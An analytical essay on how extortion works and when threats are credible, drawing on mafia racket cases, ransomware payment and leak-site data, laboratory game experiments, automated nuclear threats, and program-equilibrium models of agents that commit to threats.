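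A racket can also lose money if enough shops refuse to pay. Suppose a gang has to punish every refuser every month to keep the other shops paying. With 13 of the 20 shops refusing, it spends 65 on punishment and collects 70. With 14 refusing, it spends 70 and collects 60. If the victims also go to the police, and this raises the cost of each punishment from 5 to 20, seven refusers are enough to make the racket lose money. But the gang might punish only one refuser and hope that the rest give in, so the others have to keep refusing after the first attack.

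Some recent cases suggest that victims can resist extortion. ANSA's *20 arrests as racket victims report Palermo extortion* (2020) describes how shopkeepers in the Borgo Vecchio district reported their extortionists after years of paying, leading to the arrest of 20 bosses, clan members and enforcers. According to Addiopizzo, a beach business in the province of Palermo was rebuilt after an arson attack, and the victim joined the case against 26 alleged members of the Trabia clan. In April 2026 a business owner and a construction worker from Noce, who had resisted extortion attempts, joined another case alongside Addiopizzo.

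*The change in social norms in the Mafia's territories* (2020) concludes that Addiopizzo reduced payments in Palermo. It argues that top-down action had failed because paying had become a social norm. If so, a shopkeeper who refused in 1991 was breaking a rule that his neighbours followed, which would help explain why they blamed Grassi instead of supporting him. Scaglione and Punzo give more of the credit to the police and courts, alongside civil resistance. The effects of policing and civil resistance are hard to separate, because refusing is safer when the police have already weakened the local clan, and the police can do more when victims talk.

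The effect also seems to vary within Palermo. *Social change and anti-mafia movements* (2019) compared the locations of extortion in the city between 2004 and 2015 with those of Addiopizzo's member businesses, and found marked differences between districts.

A punishment is most likely to frighten others when the victim stands alone and the neighbours think he brought it on himself. It is more likely to backfire when other shopkeepers who refuse to pay are already organised and the police can act on what they report. This would explain why gangs like to glue shops' locks, which reminds the shopkeeper and the neighbours of the threat but is rarely serious enough to start a campaign or a major investigation.

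### What court records miss

Court records can't show what share of businesses pay, or how many of those that refuse are harmed. The database that Balletta and Lavezzi used contains about 2,300 episodes of extortion across Sicily over two decades, but only those that investigators happened to find. Much of the evidence came from the Mafia's account books, which list the people who pay, and from notes its members passed to each other and the confessions of former members. A shop that refuses and never hears from the gang again may leave no trace, so refusal probably looks both rarer and more dangerous in these records than it is.

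The records also overrepresent the provinces where the Mafia is strongest, though this may partly reflect where the police look hardest. Few victims came forward in that period, not least because Sicilians remembered Grassi's murder.

Counting attacks isn't enough to measure a racket's strength. In Smith and Varese's model, a street is peaceful when everyone pays, but it would be just as peaceful if the racket had disappeared. A rise in arson could mean that the gang is growing stronger or that more shops have started to refuse. To tell these apart, researchers would need to survey the same businesses repeatedly about demands, payments and refusals as well as attacks. Even then, owners who pay the Mafia to drive out their competitors would have good reason to lie.

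## What ransomware gangs do when victims do not pay

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files, and the attackers offer to sell the digital key needed to read them. If the victim doesn't pay, the gang only has to keep the key to carry out its threat, whereas a protection racket has to send somebody to burn the shop of an owner who refuses.

In the running example, carrying out the threat cost the extortionist 5, so the target had reason to doubt it. Withholding a key costs a ransomware gang nothing, and may even save it money, because victims who receive a key often need the gang's help to get their files working again. If that help would cost the gang 1, the gang is better off keeping the key after a final refusal. A victim who refuses to pay and has no other copy of the files can therefore be sure of losing them, even if the gang has no reputation and nobody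 else ever hears what happened.

In November 2019 a gang called Maze added a second threat. It copied victims' data and published it on a "leak site" if they didn't pay. The gang has to act to carry out this threat, but publishing takes little effort because it already has the files. A company that later receives a ransom note can look up what the gang did to earlier victims. *DarkBERT* (2023), a paper about a language model for dark-web text, reproduces a leak page headed "Wall of shame", which lists a financial company as "leaked" beside a counter showing about 30,000 views.

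Publishing a victim's data uses up the threat, because the victim then has nothing left to pay for. This is probably why gangs publish in steps. Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues report in *What To Do Against Ransomware?* that gangs typically post the victim's name when talks fail and release the data after a delay.

Gangs are less reliable about carrying out threats when doing so could lose them the ransom. They often tell victims that the price will double after 48 hours, but *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) notes that gangs rarely enforce the increase.

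### Why a gang turns down low offers

Even if the victim is sure the gang will withhold the key unless it is paid, they still have to agree on a price. A gang that would otherwise get nothing should accept any offer that covers its costs, and a victim who knows this will offer very little. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez Castro and Cartwright, 2019) addresses this problem by replacing the hostage in Selten's kidnapping game with files. If the files are worth 50, the police never catch anyone and the victim sees a 25 per cent chance of losing the files after offering nothing, the gang's best demand is 10. If the victim did not fear losing the files after a low offer, the gang could not get anything.

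A gang with many victims also has a reason to refuse low offers, since a discount for one victim may lead others to expect the same. LockBit 3.0, one of the largest gangs, seems to have followed this strategy. In 237 negotiation chats that Meurs and colleagues collected from a public archive, LockBit gave an average discount of 8 per cent, and only three of its 45 victims paid. Akira, Conti and REvil gave average discounts of 22 to 41 per cent, and about a third of their victims paid. Meurs and colleagues suspect that LockBit's strategy was a mistake. But the archive holds only chats that became public, so these rates may differ greatly from those for all victims.

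Cartwright and colleagues also show that a gang that can't tell what the files are worth may do best by setting a ransom that only some victims will pay. Those who refuse lose their files, as in the earlier example with hidden losses, except that here the gang loses nothing by punishing them.

### How many victims pay

Some of the best public records come from the Netherlands. Tom Meurs, who works for the Dutch police, and his co-authors combined police reports with the files of an incident-response firm, which helps victims recover and negotiate. Victims paid in 119 (25 per cent) of 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2022. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues used 430 cases from the same records in *Ransomware Economics* and found that 28 per cent ended in payment.

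The available figures for late 2026 come from companies that sell security services. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) covers cases the firm handled between July and September. Coveware sells incident response and belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software, so both gain if companies prepare to recover without paying. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) reports a much higher figure from a survey by Proofpoint, another security vendor.

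| Who supplied the cases | Period | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch police only | 2019–2022 | 21% |
| Incident-response firm, including cases also reported to the police | 2019–2022 | 52% |
| Coveware's clients | July–September 2026 | Just over 20% |
| Proofpoint's survey, United Kingdom | Published July 2026 | 58% |
| Proofpoint's survey, worldwide | Published July 2026 | 54% |

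The gap between the first two rows is a reason not to treat any firm's clients as typical. Victims in serious trouble are more likely both to hire experts and to pay. Coveware's figure is therefore surprisingly low for a response firm, though the company doesn't make clear whether it covers all its cases or just those involving only data theft. Coveware says payment rates rose slightly in the latest quarter but remain close to historic lows.

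In the Dutch data, working backups made the clearest difference to whether victims paid. Among victims who could fully restore their files, 11 per cent paid, compared with 27 per cent of those with no backups and 58 per cent of those whose backups had failed. The University of Twente's *Ransomware*, a summary of Meurs's doctoral research, describes organisations with recoverable backups as 27 times less likely to pay. That figure appears to be an odds ratio adjusted for other factors. The raw payment rates for victims with recoverable backups and those with none differ by a factor of only about two and a half.

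Backups should do nothing to stop a leak, so data theft gives a gang some hold over a well-prepared company. In the 430 cases, 40 per cent of victims paid when the gang had stolen data and 25 per cent when it hadn't. After adjusting for backups, insurance and other factors, Meurs and colleagues found no clear effect of theft on whether victims paid. Those who did pay, however, paid about 4.4 times as much. (The paper's abstract says 5.5, but its regression supports the lower figure.)

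### How often gangs publish the data

Nobody seems to have followed a representative group of victims who refused to pay and counted how many had their data published. The nearest evidence is the leak-page study by Meurs and colleagues, which covers 12,250 victims listed by 134 gangs up to March 2024. The share whose data the gangs published ranged from 36 per cent in Italy to 46 per cent in Brazil, and the country figures average about 39 per cent.

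That number is uncertain, partly because information on publication is missing for half of the victims. Meurs and colleagues report leaving out missing observations, but if the country figures count those victims as unpublished, the published share among the rest would be closer to 78 per cent. The sample also leaves out victims who refused to pay and never appeared on a leak page. Some listed victims may have paid later, and others had no data stolen.

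Falsely claiming to have stolen data is tempting because it takes little effort. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) describes two victims who doubted the gang's claim to have their data and refused to pay. Neither victim's data appeared on the leak site. Another victim received a list of the stolen files, which proved the theft but also helped the victim decide that the files weren't important. The victim refused to pay, and the gang published the files.

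One model of ransomware gangs' claims to have stolen data has five possible equilibria. With realistic values, gangs are likely to claim theft whether or not it happened. The model also suggests that raising the cost of false claims could have unwelcome effects, probably because victims would have more reason to believe the remaining claims. *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware* (Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright, 2023) extends the analysis to attacks in which both sides lack information.

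Even a gang that has the data may not publish it. Police officers told Meurs and colleagues that some gangs post only large organisations' data, to build a reputation for attacking prominent victims. A leak site therefore leaves out victims who refused to pay and whose data the gang never published, so a new victim who uses the site to judge the risk of a leak will probably overestimate it.

Counts of leak-site victims are a poor measure of how well extortion is working, because they can rise when fewer victims pay. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point counted a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that Comparitech, a technology research site, counted 2,627 claimed attacks in the same quarter. Suppose gangs attack 4,000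 organisations a quarter and list everyone who refuses to pay. If the share who pay falls from 50 to 25 per cent, the number of listed victims rises from 2,000 to 3,000 even though the number of attacks stays the same.

### Keys that work and data that stay stolen

Victims easily believe the threat, so a gang's harder task is to convince them that paying will help. Cartwright and colleagues considered a gang that can take the money and keep the key. If cheating saves even a little effort and brings no extra punishment, a gang with no reputation to protect will cheat. Victims who foresee this won't pay, so the gang has no reason to attack. A gang that plans to attack many victims therefore has good reason to be what Cartwright and colleagues call "tough but fair".

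Most of the Dutch payers got what they paid for. Of the 119, three received no key and eight received one that was late or worked badly at first. One manufacturer initially received only one of three keys, and got the other two by pointing out how much withholding them would hurt the gang's reputation. At least nine payers faced another demand. In the worst case, a gang accepted €10,000 and then asked for about €1.3 million, saying its price was per server. The company refused and spent between €2.5 million and €3.5 million on recovery.

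A victim who pays for a decryption key finds out within days whether it works. DeadBolt released keys automatically after payment, according to *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023). A promise to delete stolen data is much harder to check. A gang that has deleted the files looks the same as one that is keeping them for later, so even years without a leak prove little.

Police seized LockBit's systems in February 2024 in an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency, which reported that some of the data there belonged to victims who had paid. This shows that LockBit broke its promise to delete the data, but not that it used the data afterward. None of the repeat demands in the Dutch cases involved undeleted data.

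Anyone who keeps a copy of stolen data can use it to make new demands after a ransom is paid. PowerSchool, which provides software that schools use to manage pupils' records, paid a ransom after a theft in December 2024 and received assurances that the thieves had deleted the data. In May 2025, school districts in the United States and Canada received new demands based on data from the same theft. The schools still had their own reasons to fear publication, so whoever held a copy could threaten them even though PowerSchool had paid.

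A gang may fail to keep a secret even when it intends to. Coveware reports that leaked internal chats of the Silent Ransom Group, which steals data without encrypting it, identified several victims who had paid to keep their cases quiet.

Such doubts can easily make paying pointless. In the running example, paying is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of harm by more than 20 percentage points. If refusing carried a 39 per cent risk of publication, roughly the leak-page average, paying would have to bring that risk below 19 per cent.

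### What broken promises do to later payments

In the model by Cartwright and colleagues, a 20 per cent chance that the files stay lost after payment reduces the gang's best demand by 20 per cent, from 10 to 8. A gang with a poor record of restoring files should therefore have to demand less.

Payments for silence seem to have become rarer. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that nearly 25 per cent of victims paid in the gang CL0P's first mass data-theft campaign, in 2021. CL0P was on its fifth such campaign by late 2025, and Coveware thinks the method is becoming less effective.

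Coveware attributes much of the fall in payments for stolen data to victims learning that promises of deletion are unreliable. That is plausible, but the thieves' silence is also worth less to victims than it used to be. Paying rarely removes a company's legal duty to report a breach, and companies were less sure in 2021 what thieves had taken and how regulators would respond. The payment figures don't show how much each cause contributed. Payments for stolen data rose slightly in the third quarter of 2026, although Coveware considers the change normal variation.

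If distrust is the main cause, gangs should return to encrypting files, because a victim can at least check that a key works. Coveware expects some of them to do so.

### Names that gangs can throw away

A gang with a bad record can change its name. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that the average ransomware strain lasted 265 days in 2020 and 70 days in 2022. They found 19 cases of rebranding among the 134 gangs. After 17 interventions by police and others against gangs with active leak pages, eight gangs carried on, seven stopped and two rebranded. Some of the seven that stopped may have returned under new names that nobody linked to the old ones.

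A gang that changes its name loses any trust the old one had earned. A gang with a good record therefore has reason to tell victims its old name, while one that cheated its victims would rather hide it. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) treats a gang's reputation for keeping its promises as separate from its reputation for carrying out its threats. Changing names probably damages the first more, because victims of an unknown gang can still be sure that it will withhold the key if they refuse to pay, but they have no evidence that it will supply the key if they pay.

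A gang about to abandon its name, like an extortionist facing the last target, has little reason to protect its reputation. Suppose it could get another 4 from a victim who has already paid, while a clean record would earn it an extra 1 from each future victim. It gains by cheating if it expects fewer than four more victims under that name. GuidePoint Security's *awkward adolescence increased risks among immature ransomware operators*, which draws on the vendor's own cases, finds that small, immature gangs are much more likely to deceive victims, demand more money or supply tools that don't work.

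Smaller ransomware gangs may now make up more of the market. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that the ten largest groups accounted for less than half of the activity that Check Point observed, and that no gang had more than 6 per cent of Coveware's cases. When victims can't tell which gangs will honour their promises, a gang that cheats keeps its own takings, but the distrust it causes lowers the ransoms that all the others can charge. Lloyd's limits a similar problem among kidnap insurers by expelling firms that break the rules, but ransomware gangs have no comparable authority to expel cheats.

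## Experiments in which people make or judge threats

In a laboratory, an experimenter can record every refusal, whereas court files and leak sites miss many of the targets who quietly refuse. The experimenter can also set what each player stands to gain and change one thing at a time, such as the size of the demand, which is not possible in a real kidnapping. The drawback is that the players risk a few dollars instead of a shop or a relative.

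### Reputation over eight rounds

*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) reports one of the best-known experiments on reputation, which involved loans rather than threats. A borrower dealt with a series of lenders over eight rounds. Each lender knew what the borrower had done so far and decided whether to lend, and the borrower then repaid or defaulted.

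| | Lender gets | Ordinary borrower gets | Honest borrower gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Loan, repaid | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Loan, not repaid | −100 | 150 | 0 |

An ordinary borrower who repays gives up 90 to keep getting loans, much as an extortionist in the running example spends 5 on a punishment to keep other targets paying. The lenders knew there was a small chance that the borrower was honest. By the logic of Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary borrower should repay in the early rounds and default more and more often towards the end.

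People did roughly that after they had played the eight-round game many times. Camerer, Ho and Chong, who later reanalysed the data, report that ordinary borrowers rarely defaulted in early rounds but usually did in the seventh and eighth. Lenders learned to lend early and to stop near the end.

Borrowers still repaid more often, and until later in the game, than the model predicted. Camerer and Weigelt explained this by supposing that lenders came to the experiment believing there was a 17 per cent chance, on top of the announced one, that the borrower simply preferred to repay. Lending pays if the chance of repayment is above about 79 per cent. Under Kreps and Wilson's rule, the belief needed to start the lending is 0.79 to the eighth power, or about 15 per cent, so this extra belief would be enough on its own.

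Another experiment cast doubt on this explanation. Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got similar results with the same payoffs. But when they changed the borrower's payoffs, people's behaviour did not change in the direction the theory predicted, and no extra belief of this kind could account for the difference.

The theory predicts that the twentieth target in the running example will pay more readily when punishment becomes more expensive for the extortionist, and it is hard to imagine a shopkeeper reacting that way. When punishing costs 5, this target pays half the time after seeing a punishment, which is just enough for an ordinary extortionist to recover the cost. If punishing cost 8, the target would have to pay 80 per cent of the time.

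Camerer and colleagues suggest a simpler model, in which lenders just learn from what they have seen, and most borrowers realise this and deliberately teach them to lend. It correctly predicted 76 per cent of choices in data that the researchers had held back, against 72 per cent for a version of the equilibrium model that allows for mistakes. The advantage is small, but the teaching model requires much less reasoning from the players. A gang could build a reputation in the same way, by punishing refusals until the neighbours learn to pay, even if none of them works out the odds that the gang is "tough".

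In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) tested punishment directly with an eight-round version of Selten's chain-store game. A "weak" monopolist would earn more in any one round by tolerating a new competitor, while a "strong" one would earn more by fighting. Weak monopolists often fought every early entrant, even when the experiment included no strong monopolists for them to imitate.

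Both findings conflict with the theory. If everyone knows that the monopolist is weak, Selten's argument implies that it won't fight. If entrants do have doubts, then in Kreps and Wilson's model those who are certain to be fought stay out. In the laboratory, entrants came in anyway and the monopolists fought them. Jung and colleagues rejected several of the model's predictions, and their results suggest that people will carry out threats more often than the players in the model do, because the targets don't all foresee the punishment.

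None of these games let a target offer a partial concession. A two-period model from 1991 by Potters, van Winden and Mitzkewitz suggests that this omission could matter. In the model, a pressure group tries to influence a government by threatening or carrying out punishments. The model has many equilibria, but Mitzkewitz (2018), in *Theories of Bounded and Unbounded Rationality in Games of Conflict and Coordination*, reports that two methods of ruling out implausible ones often pick the same solution. In that solution, the group punishes the government even if it has already made concessions, probably because punishing early makes the group look stronger in the second period. This result is purely theoretical, but an experiment could test it by letting targets offer something before the first threat.

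### Paying to resist

An extortionist can also take advantage of someone without announcing a threat. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that when the game is repeated, one player can follow a rule that guarantees that player a larger share of the gains from cooperation, whatever the other does.

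One such rule defects in the first round and whenever the other player defected in the last round. If the other player cooperated in the last round, the rule cooperates with a probability of 69 per cent if it also cooperated in that round and 54 per cent if it defected. These probabilities ensure that, over a long game, the other player's average earnings above 1 are a third of the extortionist's. The other player still earns more by giving in. Someone who always cooperates earns about 1.9 a round while the extortionist earns 3.7, whereas someone who always defects holds both of them to about 1.

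This differs from "pay me 10 or I'll burn your shop" in two ways. The extortionist never states a demand, so the other player has to infer it from a pattern of partly random moves. The extortionist also doesn't have to harm itself to punish a refusal, because defecting earns more than cooperating in any single round. It loses only the cooperation it might have won by being more lenient.

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested such rules on 60 first-year students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program, without being told whether the opponent was a person. Thirty students faced one of two extortionate programs, and the other thirty faced one of two generous programs, whose expected earnings never exceed their partner's. All four programs made full cooperation the most profitable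 response.

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but less than the generous programs did. The stricter extortionate program made 19.2 cents a round, while the more generous of the two generous programs made 23.7. Students cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds against the extortionate programs and 68 per cent against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing generous programs.

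Resisting cost both sides money. Against the stricter program, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often earned about 1.1 cents less per round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. Over the whole game, the student lost 66 cents and the program lost €1.74. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as people paying to punish unfairness, and more than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

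But some students may not have realised that cooperation would pay. To separate these explanations, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, assigned 256 students to games of 60 or 500 rounds and told half of them that they were playing a computer.

Extortion earned more than generosity only when students knew they faced a computer and had 500 rounds to learn. The extortionate program then averaged 2.94 a round and the generous one 2.26. By the last 100 rounds, students were cooperating with the extortionate program 76 per cent of the time. Extortion didn't earn more in a long game if students weren't told about the computer, so their resistance to it wasn't only confusion. It didn't earn more in a short game even when they were told, so they also needed time to learn. People seem less willing to give up money to punish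 a machine than to punish a person.

Unlike a fixed program, a person might be taught to behave better. Milinski (2021), in *Extortion a prosocial strategy*, compares refusing to cooperate with turning down an unfair offer, which leaves both sides with less, and notes that in a repeated game the refusal may discipline the other player. But *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) reports that when the player who finished ahead received a bonus, extortionists refused to be disciplined and their partners gave in. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, found that extortion also paid when one player had more power than the other. Resistance probably works best against an extortionist who needs the target's cooperation and gains nothing extra from finishing ahead.

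### Nuclear threats that a machine would carry out

Schelling's reckless driver makes a threat believable by giving up the ability to stop. A government could try something similar by letting a computer launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union partly automated this decision with a system called Dead Hand. If the system detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

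In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether people find threats more believable when a machine would carry them out automatically. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Everyone first read an ambiguous version of this warning, which didn't mention using nuclear weapons. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. In one version, people would carry out the launch, while in the other, Russia's artificial intelligence would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected the attack.

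Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and then on Members of Parliament. The first survey stated that either Putin or "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. They removed both statements from the later surveys, partly because a real system might allow a human override, and expected this to make any effect of automation harder to find. Each member of the public read only one of the two explicit threats, while the MPs read both, in random order.

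| | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| People | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make a nuclear launch seem more likely if NATO crossed the line? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference (0.6 points) |
| Did it make people less willing to cross the line? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by 0.18 on a 7-point scale |
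| Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear difference (1.6 points) |

Explicit threats worked better than ambiguous ones. In the first survey, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 per cent after an explicit threat, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Among MPs, the effect on belief was much smaller. Their average estimate of the chance of a launch was 34.3 per cent after the ambiguous threat, 38.5 per cent after the explicit threat with human control and 39.1 per cent after the automated one.

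Automation had a less consistent effect. In the first survey, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed crossing the line when a computer would respond, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin would decide whether to respond. With the milder wording, the public still found the automated threat more believable, but automation no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to defy it. MPs thought the two threats about equally likely to be carried out, but their support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated.

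Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system that nobody can reason with, and so more inclined to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from a machine. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but a follow-up could in principle do so by asking MPs how confident they were and varying whether the public would learn that the system was automatic.

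Giving in to a threat makes sense only if it lowers the chance of harm. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of a launch by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line and by over 13 points if it didn't. Backing down therefore seemed to offer no more protection against the computer than against Putin, yet people were more inclined to back down when facing the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents might help the threatener. Fear may have that psychological effect, but someone who expects the machine to misfire anyway has less reason to give in.

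The wording also leaves some doubt about how much of the effect came from automation itself. People who read the automated version learned that Western intelligence agencies had confirmed that Putin had given the order and that the launch system was switched on. Those who read the other version learned only that he had given the order. Some of the difference could therefore reflect an extra visible step towards war. In a real crisis, a government might also be unable to check whether the machine existed, and Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that this uncertainty could weaken the threat.

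Explicit threats also provoked a public backlash. Compared with the ambiguous warning, they made people see Russia as more threatening, increased support for raising defence spending significantly and reduced support for giving up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation didn't clearly add to any of these reactions, perhaps because an explicit nuclear threat had already made them about as strong as they could get. A threatener might accept the backlash, since a concession comes at once while new weapons take years to build. An extortionist who plans to threaten the same target again has more reason to worry about it.

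### From the laboratory to real extortion

These experiments are better at showing what changes people's behaviour than at showing how often real extortionists carry out threats. When Wang and colleagues told students that they were playing a computer, nothing else about the game had to change, so the difference in cooperation has a clear cause. Comparing kidnappings cannot isolate a cause as clearly. But we can learn very little about whether a shopkeeper would risk arson from a student who gives up 66 cents to resist an unfair opponent. Even in Dufwenberg and colleagues' experiment, a few extra dollars were enough to put most people off punishing.

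Students in experiments also differ from people who choose extortion as a career, and a gang can recruit members who are unusually willing to hurt others. The lenders and borrowers in Camerer and Weigelt's experiment needed many repetitions to settle into the predicted pattern. A ransomware gang gets that much practice, but most of its victims are facing their first demand.

Simple rules can also make punishment look more common than it is. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) argue that Jung and colleagues simplified the players' choices so much that their results may not apply well to real markets. They cite a classroom experiment with a more realistic market, in which established firms only sometimes secured a monopoly. A real extortionist can also wait, lower the price or move on to somebody else, but a game that offers only "fight" or "give in" excludes those choices.

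Unlike experiments with small stakes, hypothetical scenarios can describe a nuclear war, but respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly, and they decide alone, without advisers or allies. Ordinary people can often stand in for politicians in such surveys. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which the two groups responded in the same direction more than 98 per cent of the time. They also cite studies that found larger gaps on nuclear questions, and their own results show such a gap, since the public found automated threats more believable and MPs did not.

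## Agents that can bind themselves or reveal their code

In Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys, people had to guess whether Russia's machine would launch. A software agent might remove the guesswork by letting its target read the agent's code. That would be a verifiable commitment, one whose existence and content others can check before they choose.

Much of the violence in protection rackets comes from doubt about whether the gang is armed or the caller is a real mafioso. If targets could verify an extortionist's commitment to carrying out its threats, it wouldn't need violence to prove it. But the extortionist learns nothing about the target when the target checks its code, and the check comes too late if both sides have already bound themselves.

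### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program to act for them, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge's *Program equilibrium* (2013) traces the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard, and Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) developed it formally. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also counts the weights of an AI model, a company's bylaws and a country's constitution as programs.

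Tennenholtz's main example is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect". Both programs then cooperate, and with the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 3. If one player switched to any other program, the opponent's program would defect, and the player who switched would get at most 1. Since neither player gains by switching, the pair is a "program equilibrium".

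Programs can make extortion work in the same way. Here are an extorting program for the running example and two programs that a target might submit.

```
EXTORTER
  Demand 10.
  If the target pays, leave.
  If the target refuses, execute the threat.

PAYER
  Read the extortionist's program.
  If it executes after refusal and leaves after payment, pay.
  Otherwise, refuse.

REFUSER
  Refuse, whatever the extortionist's program contains.
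```

EXTORTER collects 10 from PAYER and does no harm. The threat that failed in the one-off game now succeeds because the extortionist no longer has a choice at the last step. When EXTORTER meets REFUSER, it carries out the threat, and EXTORTER's owner loses 5 while REFUSER's owner loses 50. This pair of programs is not an equilibrium, since either owner would do better with a different program, but neither can switch once both have submitted.

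The extortionist could instead write a cautious program that reads the target's program first and threatens only targets that would pay. It would never lose 5 against REFUSER, but a target's owner who knew about it would submit REFUSER, and the cautious program would earn nothing. An extortionist who wants targets to give in has to risk threatening one that won't.

Tennenholtz proved that an outcome can be a program equilibrium as long as each player gets at least what they could secure if the other did their worst. In the running example, the extortionist can always secure 0 by leaving, and the target can secure −50 by refusing. Both "the target pays 10" and "the target refuses and nothing happens" therefore qualify. So does an outcome in which the target pays 10 and still suffers the harm half the time, for an average loss of 35. The target has no reason to change its program, because any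 change would make the harm certain. Readable programs can make a threat credible, but they don't determine how much the target pays or rule out harm after payment.

Tennenholtz's programs also compare texts exactly, so a target that meant to comply could suffer the harm because of one extra space. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run each other instead, so that programs that act the same way get the same treatment. Another approach is a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's.

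In prisoner's dilemma experiments, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other. More information could also help an extortionist, since it makes a real commitment easier to recognise.

### The advantage of committing first

A kidnapper makes a conditional commitment when he commits to freeing the hostage if the ransom is paid and cutting off another toe if it isn't. Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007) use this example in *Commitment and Extortion* and analyse games in which players make such commitments in a fixed order. They call the result an "extortion" if each player makes the best possible commitment given the earlier ones. In one of their games, Row chooses a row and Col a column, and each cell lists Row's payoff first.

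| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Without commitments, Col always prefers left, so Row plays top and both get 2. But suppose Col commits to playing right if Row plays top, and left if Row plays bottom. Row now gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so Row plays bottom and Col gets 3. Carrying out the threat would leave Col with 0 instead of 2, but Col doesn't have to, because Row plays bottom. Col couldn't have got 3 by committing to one column whatever Row did.

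Harrenstein and colleagues prove that in two-player games with conditional commitments, it never hurts to commit first. In the running example, an extortionist who commits first can demand almost 50. A target who commits first to refusing pays nothing, because the extortionist can then only lose by carrying out the threat. With three players, committing first can be a disadvantage.

They also prove that every game has an efficient extortion, meaning that no other outcome would help one player without hurting another. So threats need not lead to harm if everyone knows the payoffs, sees the earlier commitments and can't break their own. Real agents may fail to meet any of these conditions.

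In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2024) study irrevocable commitments that can depend on other players' commitments. They call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if adding such commitments, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. The running example is not resilient, because the target refuses when no one can commit but pays when the extortionist can commit first.

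Their main example compares two published designs for an escrow service, which holds a buyer's money until the goods arrive. Only one design is resilient. In the other, the seller can commit to withholding the goods unless the buyer commits to disputing the delivery even if the goods arrive. The buyer gives in and loses a deposit. The resilient design sends disputes to an outside judge who sometimes makes mistakes, so a seller who provoked a false dispute might lose that dispute.

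A third party can sometimes block a threat by making a commitment. In one of Landis and Schwartzbach's games, this works if the third party commits before the threatener but not if it commits last, so a third party that waits to see the threat may be unable to block it.

### Reading an agent's code

The programs above are a few lines long, but a neural network can contain billions of numbers, and reading them doesn't show what it will do. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how AI systems could make their intentions believable, points out that researchers have mapped the connections between a roundworm's 302 neurons but still mostly don't understand how they work. An agent could instead put its threat into a short separate program, but the target would then have to make sure that the agent hadn't arranged for something else to stop that program.

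A commenter on the essay suggested that two agents could run copies of each other in invented situations, for example to see whether the other would betray them if given the chance. This might work for threats too, as long as the copy can't tell that the situation is invented.

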